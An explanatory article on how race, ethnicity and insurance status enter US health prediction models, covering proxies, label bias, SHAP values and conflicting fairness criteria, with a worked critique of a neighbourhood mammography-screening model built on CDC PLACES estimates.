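# Race, Ethnicity and Insurance Status as Predictors in Health Models

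## How race, ethnicity and insurance enter a prediction, and what fairness can mean

Many formulas and computer models used in US health care take account of a patient's race, ethnicity or insurance status. Doctors use such models to estimate how well a kidney works or how dangerous an operation would be. Hospitals and insurers use them to pick patients for extra help, and health departments use them to find neighbourhoods where few people get screened for cancer. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as an input, according to a count that Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026).

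One calculator, which obstetricians have since revised, estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It gave lower estimates for Black and Hispanic women, which discouraged them from trying labour and made another caesarean more likely, according to Were and colleagues (2025) in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*. Were and colleagues think that including race in a model can also help patients by showing where they fare worse, so that someone can act on it. Whether it harms or helps patients depends on how race entered the model, what the model predicts, and how people use the prediction.

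### From a patient's record to a decision

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days of being sent home. Its records on past patients include predictors, such as age, diagnoses, number of earlier stays and type of insurance, and a label, which records whether the patient came back. In training, a computer adjusts a formula until its output fits those labels as closely as possible. The resulting model gives each new patient a score, such as 0.40, meaning a 40% chance of return.

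A score affects a patient only when somebody acts on it. A hospital might have a nurse telephone every patient who scores above a threshold of 0.30. Statistics alone cannot determine the threshold, which also depends on how many nurses there are, how bad it is to miss someone, and how much harm an unneeded intervention does. An unneeded operation does a lot of harm, while an unneeded call does very little. Often the score goes to a doctor, who is free to ignore it.

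In this hospital's records, the label "came back" means that the patient came back to this hospital. A patient who fell ill again but stayed at home for fear of the bill has the same label as one who recovered. Label bias occurs when such errors affect one group more than another.

### How a protected attribute gets in

Computer scientists call race or sex a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic that a decision should not be based on without good reason. Insurance status is not usually protected by law, but it enters models in the same ways.

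Race, ethnicity and insurance status enter a prediction most directly as fields in the patient's own record. The formula may add points for a field, multiply the result by a factor, or use a separate equation for each group. A model that uses race or ethnicity as a predictor is called race-aware, and one that does not is called race-unaware. Some patients report their own race and ethnicity, but staff guess for others, and Were and colleagues report that US administrative databases record race incorrectly more often for patients who are not white. The categories can also change, as they did in 2024, when the federal government added one for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. Insurance type is easier to verify because it is needed for billing, but it can change when a patient starts a new job or turns 65.

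Some models have no field for a patient's race, ethnicity or insurance and instead use the make-up of the place where the patient lives, such as the percentage of residents who are Black or uninsured. The place is usually a census tract, a small US statistical area of a few thousand people. Every resident gets the same value, so in a tract where 20% of people lack insurance, the model assigns 20% to both an insured woman and her uninsured neighbour. Any pattern the model finds may reflect the place (few clinics, slow buses) as much as the people. A relationship that holds across areas may not hold for the individuals in them, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy.

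A proxy is a variable that carries information about another, as a postcode does about race in a segregated city. Deleting the race field from a dataset leaves its proxies in place. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) note in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that scoring rules with no access to a person's group can still be biased between groups. Proxies can be hard to recognise. For example, researchers have trained models that predict race from chest X-rays. Measurement errors can also depend on race. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through a fingertip, perform worse on Black patients, and any model that uses their readings includes that error.

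The attribute can also affect a prediction through the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict. A diagnosis appears in the data only if the patient got an appointment and a clinician made the diagnosis. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used algorithm that used health costs as a proxy for health needs and so underpredicted the risk of Black patients. Removing race from the predictors does not fix this problem, because the model still learns to predict the same label.

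Developers can also use race without making it an input to the finished model. During training, they may give extra weight to records from a group with few patients. This takes little effort but can make the model fit those few records too closely. They may also transform the data to hide race from the model, but this risks removing clinical information too. After training, they can compare the model's errors across groups. That comparison requires race data even for a race-unaware model, so a hospital that has stopped recording race cannot make it.

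### What race and insurance status stand for

Race predicts many health outcomes but does not by itself explain any of them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define race in *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) as a sociopolitical construct for describing and ranking people. They define ethnicity as a grouping of people by shared national, cultural and historical background. Both differ from ancestry, which is a person's line of descent. Race and ethnicity are social in origin, but they affect where people live, what work they do, whether banks lend to them and how doctors treat them. Disadvantage in one of these areas contributes to disadvantage in others.

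A coefficient on race therefore combines the effects of things missing from the data set, such as polluted air, dangerous jobs, a long journey to a good hospital and worse treatment on arrival. *Out of the box*, an article about research on the human microbiome, argues that scientists should measure such exposures directly as causes of disease, because a race variable used in their place does not identify anything people can act on. There is some evidence that measuring them also helps prediction. Were and colleagues describe a model of death in hospital that became more accurate for Black patients once it included location, income, wealth, language and education. This result fits the view that race had been standing in for other factors, though one model does not show that such data can always replace race. Where genes matter, as they appear to for some kidney disease, the relevant fact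 is which variant a person carries, and race is only a rough indicator of that.

Researchers usually enter race as one more predictor. *Guideline-concordance along the cancer care continuum and breast cancer mortality*, a study of cancer patients on Medicare, objects that this implicitly treats differences between groups as innate and fixed. The study instead estimated the link between quality of care and survival separately within each group. The National Academies want researchers to keep recording race, because nobody can examine inequities without it, but never to present it as the cause of an individual's outcome.

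Insurance status is also a social fact. In the United States, Medicare mainly covers people over 65, Medicaid covers people on low incomes, and much private insurance comes with a job, so insurance status partly reflects age, income and employment. It also reflects ability to pay for care, since insurance lowers the price of a visit, and insured people tend to go sooner and more often. Each visit adds diagnoses, prescriptions and test results to the record, so insurance status tracks past use of care as well. An uninsured man with undiagnosed diabetes looks healthier in the data than an insured man whose doctor found the disease. Illness can also affect insurance status, since some people sign up for insurance, or qualify for it through disability, because they have become ill. If a model predicts fewer visits for uninsured people, we can't tell from the coefficient alone whether they are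 healthier or can't afford care.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on the model's purpose. An analyst who wants to explain a disparity includes race or insurance to measure the gap and see how much of it remains after adding income or distance. The findings go to people who might address the cause. A clinic that uses a prediction to make decisions wants the best available guess about each patient, and that guess changes what happens to the patient. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, observed that researchers in many disciplines conflate the two aims and assume that a model which explains well must also predict well. If uninsured patients miss more appointments, the analyst could treat this as a reason for evening hours or lower fees. A clinic could use the same coefficient in its booking software to double-book uninsured patients' slots, and those patients would then wait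 longest when they did come.

### SHAP values

Analysts often compute SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), to find out how a model uses a variable such as insurance. A SHAP value is the amount by which one predictor moves a single prediction away from the model's average prediction. A person's prediction equals the average prediction plus the SHAP values of all that person's predictors, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) states in a formula.

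In a linear model, which multiplies each predictor by a fixed coefficient and sums the results, the calculation takes one line:

SHAP value = coefficient × (the person's value − the average value)

Suppose a model of clinic visits per year subtracts 1.2 visits for anyone without insurance, and 10% of the population is uninsured. The model codes "uninsured" as 1 and "insured" as 0, so the average is 0.1. An uninsured person's SHAP value is −1.2 × (1 − 0.1), or −1.08 visits. An insured person's is −1.2 × (0 − 0.1), or +0.12 visits. The insured person's value is positive because SHAP compares each person with the population average, which the uninsured 10% lower by 0.12 visits.

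Analysts usually rank predictors across a whole population by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes. Here that average is 0.22 visits. If half the population were uninsured, it would be 0.60 with the same coefficient. A variable can therefore rank low in an importance chart because few people have it, even though it makes a large difference to those few.

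Most modern models are nonlinear, so one predictor's contribution depends on the others. Insurance status may change the prediction a lot for a poor patient and hardly at all for a rich one. A solution comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a prediction, his method starts from the average prediction, reveals the patient's predictors one at a time, and records how far the expected prediction moves when insurance status is revealed. The contribution of insurance status is the average of that movement over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up contributions, only this division meets a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the contributions sum to the prediction and that a predictor's share never falls when its effect on the output grows.

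How the method fills in predictors that are still hidden matters a good deal for race. It can draw their values from the whole population, ignoring any link with the predictors already revealed (the interventional version), or from people who resemble the patient on those revealed predictors (the observational version). Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using survey data from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. The interventional version gave body mass index a SHAP value of zero, as expected for a variable the model does not use. The observational version gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with predictors the model does use.

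The interventional version of Shapley values, which the popular *shap* software implements, always assigns race a value of zero if the model has no race field, however closely its other predictors follow race. A chart with no bar for race is therefore no evidence that the predictions are unrelated to race. Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version for explaining what a particular model does, and suggest the observational version for detecting reliance on a sensitive variable that developers have excluded. They add that simply checking correlations can also find predictors that act as surrogates for the excluded variable.

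Both versions describe the model rather than causes in the world. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a large SHAP value may come from an unmeasured proxy. In *cc-Shapley* (2026), Martin and Haufe constructed an example in which a big breakfast appears to lower the chance of diabetes.

### Calibration, error rates and three criteria

Knowing how a model uses race is not enough to tell whether its results are fair to each group. A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, about 40% of patients with a score of 40% should return. A model can be calibrated overall but badly off within groups if scores that are too high in one group cancel out scores that are too low in another.

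Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome.

Most statistical definitions of fairness between groups belong to one of three families. One of them, independence, requires scores to be unrelated to group. For example, the nurse would call the same percentage of Black and white patients. Wang and colleagues object that this is inefficient when risk differs between groups, because calling equal percentages can divert help from the sickest patients.

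Separation allows scores to differ between groups only to the extent that outcomes differ. It requires the score to be unrelated to group among patients who will return, and also among those who will not. When a threshold is applied to the score, this means equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates across groups. Nobody can verify separation until the outcomes are known, so Adibi and Sadatsafavi consider it useful for audits but of limited immediate use in the clinic.

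Sufficiency requires a score to mean the same thing in every group, so two patients who both score 40% should face the same risk whatever their race. Calibration within each group guarantees sufficiency, but a score can satisfy sufficiency and still be badly calibrated, for example if it is double the true risk for everybody.

Few medical researchers report fairness metrics. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 prominent articles on cardiovascular risk models and 22 on COVID-19 models. None of the 45 evaluated a fairness metric.

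### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose the readmission model scores two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B, and every score is either 40% or 5%. The scores are calibrated in both groups. The model gives the 40% score to 400 patients in A and 200 in B. The nurse calls everyone with the higher score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, called | 400 | 200 |
| High score, return | 160 | 80 |
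| Low score, not called | 600 | 800 |
| Low score, return | 30 | 40 |
| Base rate | 190 of 1,000 = 19% | 120 of 1,000 = 12% |
| Sensitivity | 160 of 190 = 84% | 80 of 120 = 67% |
| False-positive rate | 240 of 810 = 30% | 120 of 880 = 14% |

Sufficiency holds exactly, since a score of 40% means a 40% chance of returning in either group. Independence fails, because the nurse calls 40% of A and 20% of B. Separation also fails, because a patient who is going to return has an 84% chance of getting a call in A and a 67% chance in B. This gap arises because a larger share of B's returning patients, 40 out of 120, come from the big low-risk pool that the nurse never calls, not because anyone built in a bonus for A.

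Better programming would not remove the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that ties the quantities together. Write p for the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

In the example, PPV is 40% in both groups, so the middle term is 1.5 for both. The equation gives a false-positive rate of 0.19/0.81 × 1.5 × 0.84, or 30%, for group A and 0.12/0.88 × 1.5 × 0.67, or 14%, for group B. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, their sensitivity and false-positive rate cannot both be the same.

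Chouldechova was writing about criminal justice, where the conflict first drew public attention. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The score's defenders replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both statements were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a score that corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in both groups cannot also wrongly rate them as high risk equally often.

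Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general version for scores without any threshold, and the name "impossibility theorem" covers both results. Their argument can be applied to the numbers above. Let x be the average score of patients who do not return and y the average score of those who do. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of patients who return, so 810x + 190y = 190 for group A and 880x + 120y = 120 for group B. Separation, in their version, requires x and y to be the same in both groups. The only values that satisfy both equations are x = 0 and y = 1, which means the model gives 100% to everyone who returns and 0% to everyone else.

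All the conditions can be met only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal (in which case the two equations become one). A score that comes close to meeting them all must also come close to one of these exceptions. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores were produced, so it applies to a doctor's estimates as much as to a computer's, and to both race-aware and race-unaware models. Deleting the race field therefore does not remove the conflict. In one of the paper's examples, more women than men carry some disease. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must then either be miscalibrated for one sex or give different average scores to men and women who have the same true status.

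The hospital can still equalise some measures if it accepts the trade-offs. To raise sensitivity in B to 84%, the nurse could call about 421 of the 800 low scorers at random, but the false-positive rate in B would then rise to 59%. It would be cheaper to stop calling some of the high scorers in A. Dropping 83 of the 400 would lower sensitivity in A to 67%, but about 33 patients who will return would lose their call and nobody in B would gain one. Were and colleagues recommend that models level up and not level down, which rules out dropping calls in A but leaves open who would pay for the extra calls in B. The hospital could also match both error rates at once if it accepts that a call would then reflect a different level of risk in each group.

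Which group is treated unfairly depends on whether the flag leads to a benefit or a penalty. A telephone call is a benefit, and patients in B who need one miss out more often than those in A. If a high score instead led a surgeon to refuse an operation, the group treated unfairly would be A, because 30% of its members who would have done well would be turned away, compared with 14% in B. Chouldechova analyzed harm only in cases where a high score brings a penalty, but in health care both benefits and penalties are common.

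Researchers disagree about which criterion medicine should favour. Wang and colleagues choose separation for allocating scarce care because they think people in equal need should have an equal chance of being identified. Adibi and Sadatsafavi think sufficiency is appropriate for clinical use of lung tests, though not necessarily for employers or insurers who use the same tests. Sufficiency is useful to doctors, who need a predicted risk of 40% to mean 40%, but it is a weak guarantee on its own. If the actual rates were 19% in group A and 12% in group B, a model that gave every patient their group's rate would be perfectly calibrated in both groups, even though its scores depended only on group membership.

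Separation and sufficiency also share the weakness of treating the label as the truth. Suppose another 70 patients in B fell just as ill as those who returned but stayed at home because they had no insurance. The rate of illness would then be 19% in both groups, and the difference in base rates would exist only in the hospital's records. The model would still pass its calibration check in B, even though its scores there added up to 120 patients when 190 had fallen ill.

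## Neighbourhood race and insurance shares in a model of mammography

Mammography, an X-ray examination of the breast, can find cancer before a woman or her doctor notices any sign of it. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends it every two years for women aged 40 to 74, but screening rates vary across the country. To help explain why, Hashtarkhani, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Geospatial and Socioeconomic Disparities in Breast Cancer Screening*, trained a model on data from tens of thousands of neighbourhoods. The share of residents who are Black was the most influential predictor, and a larger share raised the predicted screening rate.

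The screening rates behind this apparent finding about neighbourhoods are model-based estimates, not direct measurements, and the government agency that produces them uses race as a predictor. The estimates also depend on women's answers to a telephone survey, and Black women's answers may overstate screening more than white women's do.

### The study and its results

The model predicted the percentage of women aged 50 to 74 in a census tract who had a mammogram in the past two years. The data came from PLACES, a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) project that publishes health estimates for small areas. Hashtarkhani and colleagues averaged the 2018 and 2020 estimates. The mean rate was about 77%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so most tracts were within a few points of each other.

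The study included only 49,118 of the country's 72,337 tracts because the rest lacked screening data. The included tracts may not be typical. Their average on CDC's social vulnerability index was 0.59, while the national average should be close to 0.5 because the index ranks tracts from 0 to 1.

Each tract had 13 predictors. Six described the residents: the percentages who were Black, Hispanic, poor, uninsured, or women aged 55 and over, and the percentage of adults with a university degree. Five described the place: population density, median home value, social vulnerability score, whether it was urban or rural, and whether it had an official shortage of primary care. The researchers used the locations of 8,706 mammography facilities to calculate the last two, the distance to the nearest facility and the number within 10 miles. The average tract was 15% Black and 13% Hispanic, and 11% of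 its residents had no insurance. The insurance figure covers people of all ages, although Medicare insures most women over 65, who are a large part of the group whose screening the model predicts.

The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts tracts by yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 30% of residents are Black. Hashtarkhani and colleagues used 500 trees, trained them on three quarters of the tracts and tested them on the rest. The forest explained 64.5% of the variation between test tracts (its R²), and its typical error was 2.06 percentage points. A model that gave every tract the average rate would typically be off by about 3.5 points. The forest also did better than a linear regression and a support vector machine, another standard method.

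SHAP values here show how many points each predictor adds to or takes from a tract's predicted rate. The Black share ranked first, followed by the number of nearby facilities and the share of graduates. Higher values of all three raised the predicted rate, as did higher home values, while a higher Hispanic share or uninsured rate lowered it. The other seven predictors mattered less.

Hashtarkhani and colleagues suggest that outreach programmes in Black communities, or greater awareness of breast cancer among Black women, may explain the effect of a neighbourhood's Black share. They also cite research suggesting that minorities who know they are at higher risk use preventive care more when access is equal. The result agrees with a national report that 82% of Black women had been screened, compared with 74% of Hispanic women. But the researchers stress that Black women are still 40% more likely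 than white women to die of breast cancer, perhaps because of delays in diagnosis and treatment after an abnormal mammogram.

They suggest that screening may be lower where the Hispanic share is higher because Hispanic women get breast cancer less often. They attribute the effects of insurance and home value to the cost of care, and the effect of education to health literacy and to jobs that come with insurance. Distance to the nearest facility mattered surprisingly little. They think this is because women also choose a facility by its price and the insurance it accepts.

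They caution that data from a single period cannot establish causes, that women may answer surveys inaccurately, and that patterns across tracts may not hold for individual women. They describe CDC's estimates as stable and accurate, but do not discuss the fact that CDC's model and theirs share several predictors.

### How CDC estimates a tract's screening rate

PLACES relies on the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, the largest telephone survey of health behaviour in the world. The survey still reaches very few women in any one tract, and CDC cannot match a respondent to an area smaller than her county. CDC therefore uses multilevel regression and poststratification, a method first developed to estimate voters' preferences in each state from national polls. Greenlund, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *PLACES*, describe how CDC applies it.

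CDC begins by fitting a model to the answers of individual respondents. For mammography, the model estimates the probability that a woman reports having had a mammogram, given her age, race or ethnicity, education and the poverty rate of her county. It also includes an adjustment for each county and each state. If more women in a county report a mammogram than these variables predict, the county's adjustment raises the probability for every woman there. In a county with few respondents, the adjustment stays close to zero because there is little evidence for a larger one.

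Next, CDC applies the model to the population of each tract. It divides residents into 208 groups by age, sex and race or ethnicity (13 × 2 × 8), and the mammography estimate uses only the groups of women aged 50 to 74. Census counts do not break these groups down by education, so CDC uses a resampling method to assign education levels. It then uses the model to estimate the probability that a woman in each group has had a mammogram.

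CDC multiplies each probability by the number of women in the group, adds up the results and divides by the total number of women. For the years in the mammography study, the numbers of women in each tract came from the 2010 census. CDC repeats the calculation 1,000 times with slightly different coefficients to reflect its uncertainty about them. It publishes the average of the 1,000 results as the tract's rate, with an interval that contains the middle 95% of them.

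The model has no adjustment for individual tracts. According to CDC's *PLACES Data FAQs*, estimates for tracts in the same county differ only because of the tracts' population mix and poverty rate. (A newer CDC description of the method mentions poverty only at the county level.) Two tracts in one county with the same population mix and poverty rate will therefore get the same estimate, even if women in one go for screening twice as often.

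### Why a second model must find race

Consider a county where CDC's model gives Black women an 80% probability of having had a mammogram and all other women 75%. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore age, education and poverty. The estimate for any tract is then an average of the two group rates, weighted by the size of each group:

estimate = 80% × Black share + 75% × (1 − Black share) = 75% + 5 points × Black share

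The table applies this formula to three tracts and lists an invented "actual" rate for each.

| Tract | Black share | Estimated rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 75.5% | 79% |
| B | 40% | 77.0% | 70% |
| C | 80% | 79.0% | 72% |

A second model trained to predict the estimated rate from the Black share will fit perfectly. Its predicted screening rate will rise by half a point for every 10-point increase in Black share, because CDC's model used a 5-point difference between groups to make the estimates. If the average tract is 15% Black, the SHAP value of the Black share in tract C is 5 × (0.80 − 0.15), or +3.25 points. None of these results depend on the last column, where screening is lower in B and C than in A.

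That difference has a basis in evidence, since CDC's model would give Black women a higher probability only if Black women in the survey reported more mammograms than other women of similar age and education in similar places. But the evidence comes from survey respondents, and applying the pattern to 49,118 tracts adds no more. A national report's finding of a high screening rate among Black women is weak confirmation, because such reports also rely on what women say in surveys.

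The same reasoning applies to Hashtarkhani and colleagues' model, though it is more complicated than the example. CDC's model uses ethnicity and education as well as race, so three of the six most influential predictors in the mammography study (the Black share, the Hispanic share and the share of graduates) had already been used to produce the label.

The random forest did not reach an R² of 100% because it could only approximate CDC's calculation. It lacked CDC's county and state adjustments, and its race shares described the whole population in 2013–2017, while CDC had counted women of particular ages in 2010. The R² of 65% therefore measures how closely the forest's predictions match the estimates from CDC's model, and how well the forest would predict actual mammograms is unknown. The test was also fairly easy because the researchers divided tracts at random, so most test tracts probably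 had neighbours in the training data with the same county adjustment.

CDC's estimation method also undermines the idea that outreach explains the effect of the Black share. CDC's *Using the Data* describes each estimate as the rate statistically expected in an area, and notes that the model cannot include the effects of local programmes. If churches in tract C persuaded every woman there to get a mammogram, C's estimate would barely change. Outreach might still have raised screening among Black women nationwide, which would increase the 5-point difference. The tract data cannot show whether it did, because they do not distinguish tracts with a programme from those without.

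The same problem affects the study's maps, which show clusters of counties with high screening rates in the east and north and clusters with low rates in the centre, the Midwest and the South. The clusters looked much the same in 2018 and 2020, and Hashtarkhani and colleagues took this as a sign of reliability. But the make-up of a county's population changes little in two years, so CDC's method would tend to produce similar maps even if women's behaviour had changed. CDC advises against using the estimates to track changes over time.

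### Insurance and clinics, which CDC's model leaves out

CDC's model does not use the uninsured rate or clinic locations. This is the opposite of the problem with race, because the estimates may not reflect these factors even if they strongly affect screening.

In *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with a simulation. They generated an outcome that depended equally on ten unrelated predictors, and trained a random forest to predict it from nine of them. They then estimated the effect of the tenth predictor, using the forest's predictions in place of the real outcome. The estimated slope was close to zero, although the true slope was 1 and the predictions fitted the real outcome well.

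In real neighbourhoods, a predictor that CDC left out can seem important because it is correlated with one that CDC used. Suppose that tracts with many uninsured people also have many Hispanic residents, and that CDC's model gives Hispanic women a lower probability of screening. Estimated screening will then be lower where more people are uninsured, even if insurance makes no difference. Including the Hispanic share in the second model reduces this error but may not remove it, because a random forest tends to spread importance across correlated predictors.

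Differences between counties are more informative, because CDC's county and state adjustments reflect what women there reported. If women in counties with many clinics report more mammograms, those counties get higher adjustments, and a second model can pick up the pattern. The same is true of the uninsured rate, which varies between states partly because some states offer Medicaid to more poor adults than others. Part of its negative effect may therefore be real, but nobody can tell from these data how large that part is.

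This may also explain why the number of facilities mattered much more than the distance to the nearest one. The number within 10 miles is similar for neighbouring tracts but very different in a big city and a rural county, so it can correlate with the county adjustments. Distance to the nearest facility varies from tract to tract within a county, and CDC's method cannot capture any effect of that variation. Distance would probably have ranked low even if it kept many women from being screened, so the result does not need to be explained by how women choose a clinic. The study is therefore weak evidence against opening a clinic closer to the people who need one.

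CDC has warned researchers about second models of this kind. Greenlund and colleagues urge caution in combining PLACES estimates with other variables, because the estimates already incorporate age, race or ethnicity, sex, education and poverty. CDC gives the same advice to anyone adjusting for an area's demographic make-up. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, Ogburn and colleagues warned more generally in 2021 that using predicted outcomes as if they were observed can distort the size and direction of associations, and even create associations between unrelated factors.

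Treating predictions as observations can bias results even when the predictions are accurate. Salerno and colleagues assigned Florida voters to racial groups by surname and then estimated turnout in each group. For voters of "other" race, the assignment was 96% accurate, but the turnout estimate was 1.7 percentage points too low. Treating predictions as observations also makes results look more certain than they are. CDC publishes an interval with every estimate, and some are very wide, but the random forest was trained on the estimates alone.

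One remedy is to measure the real outcome in a limited number of places. Suppose CDC's estimates rise by 5 points as the Black share goes from 0% to 100%. A researcher checks medical records in 200 tracts and finds that the estimates are 2 points too high where the Black share is 0% and 10 points too high where it is 100%. The error grows by 8 points, so the corrected effect of the Black share is 5 − 8 = −3 points. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this idea into a general method called prediction-powered inference, which gives valid results even when the predictions are poor.

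CDC's own validation, which Hashtarkhani and colleagues cite in support of the data, does not serve this purpose. The estimates correlated strongly with direct surveys of states, counties and cities, but Greenlund and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little comparable data to test smaller areas extensively. Comparing the estimates with another survey also cannot reveal errors that women make in answering both surveys.

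### What women report and what records show

CDC's method does not correct for people who misremember or who give the answer they think is expected. If such errors were equally common in every group, they would have little effect on which tracts ranked highest. In *Misclassification of Survey Responses and Black-White Disparity in Mammography Use*, Njai, Siegel and colleagues (2011) investigated the effect of error rates that differ between groups, using answers from 1995 to 2006 to the telephone survey that PLACES relies on.

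Njai and colleagues treated a woman's answer about whether she had had a mammogram as a test with its own sensitivity and specificity. An earlier review of 12 studies had compared women's answers with medical or billing records. In that review, sensitivity was 0.97 for both Black and white women, but specificity was 0.49 for Black women and 0.62 for white women. Nearly all women with a mammogram on record reported it, but about half of the Black women and 38% of the white women with none on record also said they had had one.

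The reported rate includes both the women who correctly say yes and those who wrongly say yes:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Njai and colleagues used:

true rate = (reported rate − 1 + specificity) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 2006, 78% of Black women and 77% of white women aged 40 and over reported having a mammogram in the past two years. For Black women, the formula gives (0.78 − 1 + 0.49) / (0.97 + 0.49 − 1) = 0.27 / 0.46, or 59%. For white women, it gives 0.39 / 0.59, or 66%. Njai and colleagues report 65%, presumably because they started from unrounded figures.

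By the corrected estimate, 59 of every 100 Black women have had a mammogram, and 57 of those 59 say so. About 21 of the other 41 also say they have had one, which brings the reported total to 78. Black women's rate was 1 point higher than white women's in the survey but 6 points lower after correction. In 1995 both groups had reported 70%, and the corrected rates were 41% for Black women and 54% for white women. Over the whole period, the corrected rate was about 9 points lower for Black women. Njai and colleagues think this could help explain why Black women more often have advanced cancer when they are diagnosed.

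The correction's accuracy depends on the two specificities, and these estimates are old and uncertain. Most of the validation studies date from the 1990s. They included about 1,000 Black women, generally from convenience samples such as the patients of particular clinics, and did not account for income or education. The 95% confidence interval for Black women's specificity ran from 0.42 to 0.57. For their true rate in 2006, the formula gives 51% at the lower end of that interval and 65% at the upper end, where the gap with white women almost disappears.

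Records can be wrong too. AHRQ, a federal agency that funds research on health care quality, summarised a 2006 study by Holt and colleagues that compared older women's answers with their Medicare claims for 1998 to 2002. About 52% of white women, 45% of Black women and 46% of Hispanic women reported a mammogram, but claims confirmed one for only 45%, 29% and 31%. Claims therefore confirmed 87% of white women's reports, 64% of Black women's and 67% of Hispanic women's. Minority women may have over-reported more often, or the clinics that treated them may have billed Medicare less reliably, in which case the women's reports were right and the records were incomplete.

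Other evidence of over-reporting comes from survey answers alone. *Factors associated with mammography use*, a comparison of two national surveys, cites research in which slightly more women reported a mammogram in the past year, when asked one way, than in the past two years, when asked another way. These answers cannot all be correct, and the inconsistency tended to be greater among Black women. Njai and colleagues mention that in 1992, when interviewers explained that a mammogram involves pressing the breast between two plates, fewer women said they had had one. The drop was larger among Black women, some of whom may have confused mammograms with another examination.

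Newer data suggest a smaller difference between Black and white women, at least among those on Medicare. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives rates from 2022 claims in *Breast Cancer Screening Disparities in People Enrolled in Medicare* (2024). In traditional Medicare, 35% of white women, 33% of Black women and 23% of Hispanic women had a screening mammogram that year. These rates are lower than the survey's partly because they cover one year and include women over 74. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, Black and Hispanic women aged 50 to 74 were more likely than white women to be up to date with screening. This is evidence against explaining the low rate for Hispanic women in traditional Medicare by their lower risk of cancer alone.

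Kessler, Comstock and colleagues (2026) made the latest check of survey answers against medical records, in *Measuring the Validity of Survey Questions*. They surveyed 1,770 adults about screening for four kinds of cancer, using questions from a different national survey. Agreement was good for breast screening, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Across the four cancers, people reported between 12% and about 50% more screening than their records showed. These results combine all races, and the participants came from only four health systems, three in Washington state and one in Michigan. The results make it likely that women now report mammograms more accurately than the old review found, but they do not show whether accuracy still differs by race.

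Together these studies give good reason to doubt that Black women are screened more than white women, but not enough to conclude that they are screened less. If the errors differ by race, the PLACES estimates have label bias, and a second model trained on them will reproduce it.

### Sending out a mobile unit

Hashtarkhani and colleagues wanted to explain a disparity, but they also hope their findings will help direct programmes to areas with low screening rates. Governments already use estimates like these to decide who gets help. Greenlund and colleagues report that CDC used county obesity estimates, made with the PLACES method, to determine eligibility for its High Obesity Program.

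If the health department in the example county had one mobile mammography unit, it might send it first to the tract with the lowest predicted screening rate. Tract A, which is 10% Black, has a predicted rate of 75.5%, while tract C, which is 80% Black, has 79%. If each has 1,000 women aged 50 to 74, the department would expect 245 unscreened women in A and 210 in C, so it would send the unit to A first and to C last. The two tracts differ only in racial make-up, so C has a lower priority purely because more of its residents are Black.

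Suppose that women in this county misreport mammograms as often as the old validation studies found, with the figures for white women applying to everyone who is not Black. Reported rates of 80% among Black women and 75% among everyone else then both correspond to a true rate of 63%. Each tract has about 370 unscreened women, so the department has ranked the tracts by a difference in survey error. With the 2006 rates, the department would rank A and C in the wrong order, because predicted screening would be 77.1% in A and 77.8% in C, while true screening would be 64.4% and 60.2%.

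A higher Hispanic share or uninsured rate has the opposite effect, lowering the predicted mammography rate and so moving a tract up the list. For Hispanic areas this may often be right, given the claims data from traditional Medicare. Holt and colleagues' comparison suggests that the survey may even understate how far behind Hispanic women are.

Removing the Black share from the second model would not give C a fair place in the queue, because CDC has already used race to calculate the label. Ranking tracts directly by the PLACES estimates would have the same problem. Greenlund and colleagues recommend considering direct measurements where reliable ones exist. Here, these could be clinic records or insurance claims, though they miss women who have neither a clinic nor insurance. The department might also decide that equal screening rates do not mean equal need, because Black women are more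 likely to die of breast cancer.

The department could not use later PLACES estimates to check whether it had chosen well. Even if the unit spent a year in tract A and screened every woman there, the tract's population would be much the same, so its estimate would hardly change and it would still be at the top of the list the following year.

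## Explaining a disparity versus ranking places, in diabetes and suicide models

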